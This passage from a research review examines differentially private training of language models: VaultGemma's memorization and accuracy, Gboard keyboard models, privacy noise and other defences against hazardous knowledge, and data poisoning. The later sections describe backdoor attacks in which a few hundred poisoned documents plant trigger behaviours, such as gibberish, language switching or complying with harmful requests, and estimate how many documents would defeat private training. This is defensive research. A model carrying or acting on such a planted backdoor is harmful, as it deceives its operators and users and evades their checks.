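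The BoolQ scores are even weaker evidence of preserved ability than they appear in the table. About 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score as well as VaultGemma and GPT-2.

A low trivia score alongside a respectable PIQA score is also normal for a weak model. GPT-2, which was trained without privacy noise, shows the same pattern more strongly. VaultGemma answers nearly twice as many trivia questions as GPT-2 but does worse on PIQA and HellaSwag. This doesn't show that private training favours knowledge either, because GPT-2 was trained on far less text and its developers had removed Wikipedia from that text. A better test would compare VaultGemma with a non-private model trained on the same data and stopped at the same loss. If the non-private model answered more trivia questions, private training would be the likely cause of the difference.

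Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy explains only part of the gap between it and VaultGemma. GPT-2's ARC-C score may be a mistake, because it puts GPT-2 ahead of Gemma 3 on hard questions even though GPT-2 is 20 points behind on easy ones. The technical report and the model card list the same HellaSwag score for VaultGemma but differ on whether the model saw ten worked examples first or none.

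### Two memorization tests with different results

Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data, spread evenly across its sources. The model completed none of them, even approximately. The same test detected memorization in every ordinary Gemma model. Newer Gemma models memorize less than older ones, but VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe, so a newer recipe cannot explain the result.

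Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead looked for passages that a model was likely to have memorized. They used an existing benchmark drawn from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The benchmark excludes passages that merely repeat a few tokens, and the final set has 14,460 passages.

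| Model | Exact, next 50 tokens | Within 10% | Exact in at least one of five tries | Exact, next 75 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

VaultGemma therefore completed about 1,100 passages exactly, roughly 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B.

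Both results can be correct because the two tests sampled different text. Most passages in a broad sample of web text probably occur once or a few times, but Diwan and colleagues chose only repeated ones. With no completions in a million independent samples, the true rate in Google's test is probably below 3 in a million. If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of passages like those in the Pile benchmark, such passages could make up at most about 1 in 25,000 of the text Google sampled. That is plausible because Google filtered its data to reduce recitation, but nobody outside the company can check it.

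The completions are consistent with the privacy guarantee, which weakens with each extra copy of a passage. If a passage is unpredictable and occurs in only five of VaultGemma's training sequences, then by the group privacy formula, training has at most about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of producing a model that completes it. So almost all of the 1,100 completed passages must have been partly predictable or supported by many more than five training sequences.

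VaultGemma completed the standard code that Apple's Xcode software inserts into new iPhone apps, which is probably both repeated often in the training data and predictable, since it is very common online and follows a fixed pattern. Predictability does not so easily explain another example from Diwan and colleagues, in which the model completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random. If nothing in the prompt revealed the second half, about a dozen or more training sequences must have contained the hash.

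The 7.6% figure is hard to interpret as a rate of memorization, because the overlap between the Pile and VaultGemma's training data is unknown. A passage with five copies in the Pile could have thousands in VaultGemma's data, or none. The test also had no comparison model that had never seen the passages, and the experiments on deleted text showed that models can complete boilerplate without having trained on an exact copy. The benchmark may have made such completions more likely by keeping only passages that a model could produce from some prompt.

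The models in this comparison differ in more than private training. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data but has twice as many parameters, and larger models usually memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a weaker language model than either, so it would complete fewer predictable passages even if privacy had no specific effect on memorization.

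Results for longer passages are a little more informative because guesswork should fail more often on them, so a larger share of the completions may reflect real memorization. VaultGemma's rate was 30% below Gemma 2's for 50 tokens and 45% below it for 75. This is only weak evidence that private training reduces memorization, since the comparison covers just two models of different sizes.

### A test for personal data

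Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts, such as the start of a sentence that would give someone's phone number or email address. In two cases, the output contained details that matched public information about a real person. One of these people worked for a London council.

This does not establish that VaultGemma memorized anyone's data. Diwan and colleagues say that the test is not calibrated evidence of memorization, because they could not check the training data. A model can also produce a real person's details by combining a common name with a large employer and that employer's usual email format.

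The reported rate of 1% means little because the 200 attempts used at most 60 different prompts, built from six templates and ten first names. The team always took the model's most likely output, so a repeated prompt would normally give the same answer. The attempts therefore produced at most about 60 different answers, and the two matches may have come from the same prompt. A useful follow-up would compare the match rate with that of a model that had never seen the relevant pages.

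### Factual accuracy of generated articles

Recitation tests do not measure VaultGemma's knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues gave it the article-writing task they had used for privately fine-tuned models and scored the output with the same automatic checker. The table gives the average share of generated claims that the real Wikipedia article supported.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older articles |
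|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 49.6% | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was significantly less accurate than every ordinary Gemma model on all three sets. Gemma 2 2B is the most useful comparison because it was trained on the same data, though its extra parameters probably account for part of the difference.

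On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which predates the articles. One of two significance tests slightly favoured GPT-2 XL. This is a poor result for a model whose training data probably included most of the articles, but it doesn't mean that VaultGemma learned nothing about the subjects. Many of the scientific ideas are older than their Wikipedia articles, so GPT-2 XL could have learned about them from other sources. Both models could also have scored points with general statements that fit almost any article on a similar subject.

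VaultGemma beat GPT-2 XL by 15.5 points on AI topics, most of which did not exist in 2019. That is about 70% of Gemma 2's lead over GPT-2 XL. Part of VaultGemma's lead could come from a better general understanding of the field, but it probably also learned some new facts despite the noise. Well-known AI products appear on many web pages, while a specialized medical technique may appear on only a few. This would explain the different results on the two subjects, but Ramesh and colleagues could not count the supporting pages.

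Ramesh and colleagues assume that the Gemma models' training data included all of the articles. This can't be true of every AI topic, since AlphaEvolve dates from 2025 and Google released Gemma 2 in 2024. Missing articles would affect VaultGemma and Gemma 2 equally, because they were trained on the same data, but would lower both scores.

Google describes the expected pattern in its announcement of *VaultGemma*. If a fact appears in a single training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply information that appears in many sequences. Google doesn't say how many sequences are enough, but the controlled experiments suggest the number can be in the hundreds. VaultGemma's trivia score is consistent with a high threshold, since trivia questions usually concern people and events that many pages mention.

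### Private models in Google's keyboard

Gboard, the keyboard on many Android phones, uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing. Google trains them by federated learning, which originally kept users' typing on their phones. *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the first next-word model that Google trained at this scale with clipping and noise. The model had no formal privacy guarantee because Google could not choose phones at random, as the proof required.

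Google later solved this problem with DP-FTRL. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report more than twenty deployed models with formal privacy guarantees and say that Google will require such a guarantee for every new neural language model in Gboard. The privacy unit is everything a device contributes, which is the same as user-level privacy for people with one device. For seven of the models, ε was between 5.1 and 9.6 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

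These models are much smaller than VaultGemma, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Google first pretrained them on public web text and then used updates from at least 6,500 phones in each round of private training. In live tests on US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private models replaced ordinary neural networks, and next-word accuracy rose by 0.1% to 0.4%. US users chose the suggestions slightly less often, while users in the other two groups chose them slightly more often.

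Private training worked well here partly because the task is simple and there are many users. Languages with fewer users are harder to protect. Google estimated that about 830,000 devices were available for European Portuguese and 16.6 million for Brazilian Portuguese. Each European Portuguese phone had to take part in training more often, and the resulting model used about four times as much privacy budget. Google measured this budget in zCDP, a version of differential privacy that makes it easier to add up the leakage from many steps.

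*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that reduces the budget further. Phones now upload encrypted typing data to secure hardware on Google's servers. The hardware releases the data only to programs that Google has published in advance, so outsiders can check how those programs add noise. Because the data are already on the server, Google can use every phone's contribution equally often and spread the uses far apart, which reduces the noise needed for the same guarantee.

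With this system, the zCDP privacy budget for the US and other English typing model fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Under the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell from roughly 8.3 to 4.7. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same.

The new system also includes people the old one missed. In an earlier training run for Japanese, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and phones that were often available were more likely to be selected. The new run used all 17.8 million uploads equally. More contributors could help the model learn less common words, but Daly and colleagues did not test this.

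### What keyboard models reveal about rare words

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare words, because common words make up most of what people type. Suppose rare words account for 1% of typed words and an ordinary model predicts 5% of them correctly. A private model that predicted none of them would lose only 0.05 percentage points of overall accuracy. The accuracy measure that Google tracks during training also excludes any word outside the Gboard models' fixed vocabularies, which contain about 10,000 to 30,000 words.

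McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) examined word frequency in an early experiment, reported in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. They trained keyboard-style models on posts by 763,430 Reddit users. With ε at about 4.6, they estimated next-word accuracy at 17.5%, compared with 17.6% for ordinary training. They suspected that noise might push the model towards common words, since it receives fewer real updates for rare ones, so they counted how many of each model's ten most likely suggestions were among the 10, 50 or 100 most common words.

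Noise made little difference to these counts until it was strong enough to lower overall accuracy. Even then, the private models did not favour common words more than less noisy models of similar quality did. This resembles the result for image classes, where stopping ordinary training early produced similar gaps. But the measure is too coarse to register a model switching from the 9,000th most common word to the 900th. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who also trained on Reddit posts, found that their private model used a smaller vocabulary than the ordinary one.

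A word outside a Gboard model's vocabulary has to pass a separate private count before the model can learn it. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that builds new words one character at a time. If "COV" is already a common beginning, a phone whose owner has typed "COVID-19" can report "COVI". Each phone randomizes its report before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey. The server keeps the most frequent beginnings and collects the next character from a new group of phones.

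Google ran this count with 15 million US English users. A word with fewer than 45 contributions had at most a 5% chance of appearing in the results. After pooling, the guarantee was ε = 0.315 for each contributed word, not for everything a user typed. The discovered words included "dragonborn", "srry" and the Spanish "tiene". All the discovered words together accounted for only 16.8% of the out-of-vocabulary words in a test group's typing. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google has since moved to a different private system, which looks for new words in more than 900 languages and still filters out rare words.

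Many rare words never enter a Gboard model's vocabulary, so the noise added in training cannot be the only cause of Gboard's weaknesses with these words. To isolate the effect of that noise, Google would have to compare private and non-private models with the same vocabulary and report accuracy separately for words of different frequencies. Frequency would have to be measured by how many users type a word rather than how often it is typed, because the privacy unit is the user.

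## Whether privacy noise could limit hazardous knowledge

Private training makes a model worse at learning obscure facts, and the noise affects dangerous and harmless facts in the same way. Private training might therefore keep out some hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. Whether this would justify the loss of useful knowledge depends mainly on how many records state the dangerous facts and how many state the useful ones.

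### The case for private training

Suppose a single web page gives the missing step of a dangerous procedure, and nothing else in the training data reveals it. If a model trained without that page would have to guess among a thousand possibilities, training on the page at ε = 2 could raise its chance of naming the step from 0.1% to at most about 0.7%. Measured protection is often much stronger than the guarantee, since private models have failed to learn facts that appeared in dozens or hundreds of records.

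The main attraction of privacy noise is that nobody has to find the hazardous text first. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that developers can't easily make sure they have removed every harmful text from large training datasets. Experts also have to decide what is dangerous before they can build a filter. Privacy noise would apply to a rare fact even if nobody recognized the danger until after training.

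### Why the guarantee doesn't cover topics

The privacy guarantee covers individual records, but hazardous knowledge is usually spread across many records on a topic. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that a private model barely depends on any one record, so removing that record's influence takes no work. The model can still learn a subject well from many records, so removing its knowledge of that subject could take major changes.

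Dangerous subjects have a large literature. One standard collection of papers on risky biology contains 24,453 documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built several filters for this kind of text, and the most lenient one removed 0.94% of their pretraining documents, which would be nearly two million in a dataset of 200 million. These figures count documents on a topic, some of them false alarms, so they don't show how many documents state any particular fact. But a finding that later papers, reviews and textbooks repeat could easily appear in hundreds of documents.

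A model may also work out a dangerous detail from ordinary science. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that harmful capabilities can emerge from combinations of beneficial knowledge. Noise that hides one paper does little to stop a model from learning general virology from thousands of others and using it to infer the dangerous detail.

Finally, users can supply the knowledge a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could answer questions about risky biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A privately trained model with good reading comprehension could presumably do the same. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further without noise. Noor and colleagues did this with VaultGemma, and it learned new secrets. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien argues that these two reasons make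 filtering alone insufficient for openly released models. Both apply equally to privacy noise.

### When the noise would do more good than harm

Even in ordinary training, models learn few of the facts that appear only once in the data, and they still learn very frequent facts when privacy noise is added. The noise therefore prevents them from learning facts of intermediate frequency, which they would have learned in ordinary training.

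Let H be the number of hazardous facts that an ordinary model would learn, and U the number of useful ones. Let L_H and L_U be the shares of each that the model loses because of the noise. If each lost hazardous fact prevents an average harm h, and each lost useful fact costs an average benefit u, private training has a net benefit when

H × L_H × h > U × L_U × u

or, rearranged,

L_H / L_U > (U × u) / (H × h)

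In an invented example, a model trained without noise learns 1,000 hazardous facts and a million useful ones. If noise removes 60% of the hazardous facts and 40% of the useful ones, the model loses 600 hazardous facts and 400,000 useful ones. The noise is worthwhile only if a hazardous fact does at least 667 times as much harm as a useful fact does good. For a filter that removed 90% of the hazardous facts and 1% of the useful ones, that ratio would need to be only about 11.

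If hazardous facts and facts worth keeping have the same distribution of support counts, L_H and L_U are about equal. The noise could still have a net benefit if the hazardous facts were dangerous enough, but so could any other method that keeps a model from learning rare facts, such as training a smaller model. The noise is selective only if the hazardous facts have lower support counts than the facts worth keeping.

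Nobody seems to have measured whether dangerous facts are rarer in training data than useful ones. Secrecy and self-censorship probably keep some dangerous details rare. But information about treatments for rare diseases, repairs for old machines and the grammar of small languages is rare too, and there are far more useful facts than dangerous ones.

A dangerous procedure may need many details at once, which strengthens the case for using noise. If it has ten rare steps and the model independently retains each with a probability of 80%, the model has only about an 11% chance of retaining all ten. But it would be missing only two steps on average, and a determined user may find those elsewhere. Noise would also make the model lose steps from useful procedures that depend on rare details.

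### Treating a flagged corpus as one record

Could a developer get around the problem of topics by changing the privacy unit? Suppose someone has flagged a corpus F of hazardous documents, and D is the rest of the data. If all of F counts as one record, the guarantee becomes

Pr[A(D ∪ F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D) ∈ S] + δ

This limits what the model learns from the whole corpus, however often the documents repeat one another. Achieving the same limit with document-level privacy through the general group bound would be impractical, because a combined ε of 2 for the 24,453 papers would require an ε of about 0.00008 per paper. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) addresses the general version of this problem and proves tight limits on how many records such a method can cover without spoiling accuracy.

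But the right-hand side of the inequality describes a model trained without F, and the developer can just train that model. Leaving out F removes its influence exactly (ε = 0 and δ = 0) without any noise. By comparison, corpus-level privacy at ε = 2 would be a weak safeguard, because it would allow the chance of a correct answer on a four-option multiple-choice question to rise from 25% to about 90%.

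The algorithm leads to the same conclusion. At each step, a corpus-level version of DP-SGD would add up the gradients from F, clip the total to length C and add noise of size σC to the model's update. Lowering C reduces both the noise and how much the model can learn from F, and at C = 0 both are zero.

A developer might still want to keep F for its useful content, such as vaccine research. Corpus-level privacy limits everything a model could learn only from F, whether useful or harmful. It also requires someone to flag the documents first, which gives up the main advantage of private training.

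Document-level noise could still help with documents the filter missed. If 500 documents state a fact and a filter catches 98% of them, ten remain, which is probably too few for a private model to learn the fact. An ordinary model might not learn much from ten documents either, so the noise may add little. However, a few documents can sometimes have large effects, as the next section describes for text that attackers plant on purpose. Filter errors also tend to cluster. For example, a filter built from English papers might miss every document in another language, leaving enough copies for either model to learn from.

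### WMDP, the usual test

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). The experts left out sensitive information, so the questions measure knowledge that is related to hazardous knowledge but fairly harmless itself.

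A high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model could help build a weapon. *Token Buncher* (2025) argues that much of the benchmark tests benign specialist knowledge, such as the advantages of a method for screening DNA orders. Some correct answers can also be guessed from their length. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing.

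They made two stricter versions. One leaves out the questions that three language models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on risky biology. The strict version removes every document with at least two of these terms. The milder version sends those documents to a small classifier, which decides which of them to remove. They could use a different version of the filter for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialist text.

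| Filter | Strict multiple choice | Separate answers | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, then classifier for the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the model couldn't compare the answer options, filtering lowered its score to about the level of guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice test, filtering removed only 42% to 50% of the margin above guessing, though some of the remaining margin may reflect test-taking tricks rather than knowledge. Filtering had only small drawbacks. When the blocklist was used throughout training, the margin above guessing on MMLU, which includes some biology and virology, fell by 9%. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation. VaultGemma fell much further behind ordinary models, though privacy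 was not the only reason.

Filtering also made models more resistant than the other defences did to relearning the knowledge, through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of risky biology. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, wore off even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Filtering couldn't stop a model from using an answer supplied in the prompt, but circuit breaking helped. No combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied passage together.

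Some AI companies also filter their training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful weapons knowledge by a third while preserving useful abilities. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open model (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

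Filtering out whole documents also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal on biology and about as well as normal on other subjects.

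For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did. Privacy noise cannot be targeted this way, because clipping and noise affect the harmful and harmless parts of a record alike.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Developers can also train a model on the hazardous text but direct what it learns from that text into a small set of weights, which they later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of every 32 attention heads and 64 of every 4,096 other internal units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only those weights. For some of the other articles, the team switched the reserved weights off so the model learned to work without them.

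Deleting the reserved weights left the model worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data. It kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained with a strict filter that also removed those subjects. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5% less computation. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, about the same as for the strict filter, compared with 13 million after RMU, a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

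This approach partly solves the problem of unlabelled text, and it does so without privacy noise. Once the reserved weights specialize in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic also updates mostly those weights. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining weights learned only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

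Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used a method called GRAM to give a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A company could switch on the virology module for vaccine researchers only. When all the data was labeled, GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models of up to five billion parameters. When half the data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model predicted text in the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering left much more of the knowledge in place, with a figure of 85%.

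Both teams measured how well their models predict text, and neither reported WMDP scores. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for WMDP to be meaningful. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Unlearning and marking

Unlearning methods change a model that has already learned the hazardous material. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduces one such method along with its test questions, and reports that the method also lowered accuracy in introductory virology and computer security.

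In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) keep hazardous knowledge in the model and try to control when the model uses it. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences and train the model further on the marked text. They then teach it to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The company running the model never adds the marker for ordinary users, and a user who types it still gets a refusal.

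The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous text, and NPO trains the model to give hazardous answers a lower probability. The MMLU column averages scores on biology, virology and subjects outside science. The last two columns show results from tests where the model had to write its own answers.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Hazardous questions, written | Virology questions, written |
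|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% | 42.7% | 34.3% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% | 5.3% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 8.4% | 24.7% |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing. Marking preserved more benign knowledge than the other methods, but the model still refused 30% of the written virology questions. It may also still have the hazardous knowledge despite its low WMDP score. Lee and colleagues designed the method for companies that keep their weights private, and their threat model excludes attackers who have the weights. Filtering suits open models better because the model never trains on the flagged material.

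Unlearning can cause much less collateral damage if it removes less. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) identifies the directions in a model's internal activity that matter for benign questions and leaves them unchanged. One version of the method kept at least 99.6% accuracy on matched benign questions. It lowered the cybersecurity score on WMDP from 38.4% to 31.5% in one model, but only from 41.1% to 39.1% in another. Both versions kept their effect through 100 steps of retraining, a much shorter test than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used.

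### An experiment to test the idea

No published study seems to have trained a language model with differential privacy and then measured its hazardous knowledge. Anyone could run WMDP on VaultGemma, but a low score would be weak evidence that privacy noise limits hazardous knowledge. The model does no better than guessing on hard school science, so it would probably fail difficult biology questions whether or not they were dangerous.

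A useful experiment would train five kinds of model with the same design and data source:

1. An ordinary model trained on all the data.
2. Private models trained on all the data, at several values of ε.
3. Ordinary models stopped early, when each matches a private model's loss on general text.
4. An ordinary model trained on filtered data.
5. Private models trained on filtered data.

Comparing the private models with the ones stopped early would show whether noise reduces hazardous knowledge more than making a model weaker overall does. The ordinary model trained on filtered data would show whether a developer could get the same protection more cheaply. The private models trained on filtered data would show whether noise limits what a model learns from hazardous documents that the filter missed.

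The researchers could plant invented, harmless facts in between 1 and 1,000 records each, worded differently every time, and label half of the facts forbidden. The filter would target only the forbidden facts and miss a known share of their records. On unfiltered data, a private model should lose forbidden and permitted facts equally among those that appear in the same number of records, because the noise does not depend on the label. The test should also include real questions from the stricter versions of WMDP and equally difficult questions on benign biology, with an estimate of how many training records support each one. The researchers should then retrain every model on the missing material, and also supply it in prompts, to see how easily each model recovers the knowledge.

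Training all these models from scratch would be expensive, since each has to be good enough to answer specialist questions. A cheaper experiment could start from one of O'Brien and colleagues' published filtered models and continue training it on a mixture of risky and ordinary biology papers, with and without differential privacy. This would test how a model acquires new knowledge, but not the effects of private pretraining.

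Researchers could start with the support counts, which require no new training runs. Liu and colleagues estimated them for news by retrieving likely articles and checking whether each one enabled a language model to answer the question. The same method could be applied to hazardous and benign biology questions in an open pretraining dataset. If the hazardous facts had support counts as high as the benign ones, document-level noise could not remove them selectively, and the expensive training runs would be hard to justify.

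## Behaviour planted by a few training documents

Private training gives each record very little influence, which makes it hard to plant a behaviour with one document, just as it makes it hard for a model to learn a phone number from one record. But an attacker can write more than one document, so whether private training works as a defence depends on how many documents the attack needs and how many the noise can hide.

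### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Some attackers try to make the model less accurate in general, and others try to make it get one particular input wrong. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in a picture. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

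Developers train language models on public web pages, which attackers can write or edit. A poisoned page doesn't have to mention anything dangerous, so a filter for hazardous text may let it through. Private training is appealing here, as it is for hazardous facts, because the developer doesn't have to find the text first.

### 250 poisoned documents

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the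 data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor made the models write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might take more documents.

Further experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, poisoned fine-tuning data made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. In both, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

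### What the privacy guarantee allows

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much a private training procedure limits an attacker who changes k records. When δ = 0, their theorem implies that

chance that the attack fails ≥ e^(−kε) × chance that it would fail without the poison

Group privacy also limits the chance that k poisoned records succeed to e^(kε) times the chance without them. If the planted behaviour would appear by accident in 1% of training runs, then at ε = 1 one poisoned record could raise that to at most 2.7%, three to 20% and five to 99%. When δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker, and a finite number of records may be enough to make the attack certain to succeed.

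At ε = 2, 250 poisoned records give a factor of e^500, or about 10²¹⁷, so the guarantee is meaningless. Better accounting would not help, because Ganesh's lower limit for the combined ε would still be 500. To get a combined ε of 2, a developer would need an ε of 0.008 per document. With VaultGemma's unit of 1,024 tokens, the number of records would be even higher, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and would fill at least 400 sequences.

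Treating everything from one website as a single record would restore the guarantee against 250 poisoned pages on that site, but an attacker could spread the pages over many sites.

### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

The measured protection is much stronger than the guarantee. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They added a trigger word to some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences the attacker's chosen label. The table shows how often the model then gave that label to test sentences containing the trigger, averaged over five runs.

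| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor with 67 poisoned records, stopped it about half the time with 673 and failed to stop it with 3,367. A model trained without privacy on clean data classified 95.8% of normal test sentences correctly. Private training lowered this by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and at most 7.6 at ε = 1. The weaker privacy setting, ε = 8, was the better choice here because it gave nearly the same protection against the backdoor with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

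Waheed and colleagues say that these results follow the group privacy bound. The bound predicts that protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, but it doesn't explain the number at which protection ended. At ε = 1 it guarantees practically nothing for 67 records. If the bound determined how many records the model could withstand, that number should have been about eight times higher at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, but the two budgets gave similar results. This may be because the noise differed much less than ε did. Clipping could also explain the similarity, since both private models used it, but the experiment did not test clipping alone.

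ONION, a defence designed for this kind of attack, was more dependable. It uses a language model to detect and delete words that seem out of place. It held the attack's success rate at 7% to 8% for every number of poisoned records tested, and lowered accuracy by about two points. But such a filter can easily detect a meaningless trigger word, and a natural phrase would probably be harder to detect.

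These results don't show whether private pretraining would have stopped the 250-document attack. The signal-to-noise estimate for VaultGemma suggests that it might not have, because 400 perfectly aligned sequences would push the model about eight times as far as the noise. But that estimate greatly overstated how easily private models learn facts. In the film review test, an attacker needed between 10 and 50 times as many records to defeat private training as ordinary training. If the same factor applied to pretraining, the attack would take roughly 2,500 to 12,500 documents, still a tiny part of the web.

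Private pretraining would also reduce accuracy much more than private fine-tuning does, as VaultGemma's benchmark scores suggest. But private fine-tuning does nothing to remove a backdoor the model learned in ordinary pretraining.

### Clipping, noise and conflicting results

Earlier studies disagree about whether, and why, private training helps against poisoning. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples produce much larger gradients than clean ones and that these gradients point in different directions. Clipping removes the size advantage. If a poisoned record's gradient is 20 times the clipping limit, the attacker needs about 20 times as many records to have the same effect on the update. In their experiments, DP-SGD reduced the damage from attacks on overall accuracy and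 made targeted attacks harder.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) provides evidence that clipping can weaken a backdoor even without noise. With clipping alone, a standard backdoor in a set of clothing pictures affected the model so little that the audit could establish only that ε was at least 0.11, although the true ε was infinite because no noise was added. Standard attacks rely on large gradients, which clipping shrinks, so the team designed poison that would keep more of its effect after clipping. Testing with only standard attacks therefore makes clipping look safer than it is.

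*Witches' Brew* (2020) instead treats noise as the main defence and cites Hong and colleagues for this view. Its experiments clipped the average gradient of each batch rather than each record's gradient, so they cannot show how well standard DP-SGD works. They do show that an attacker who knew the noise level could prepare poison that allowed for it.

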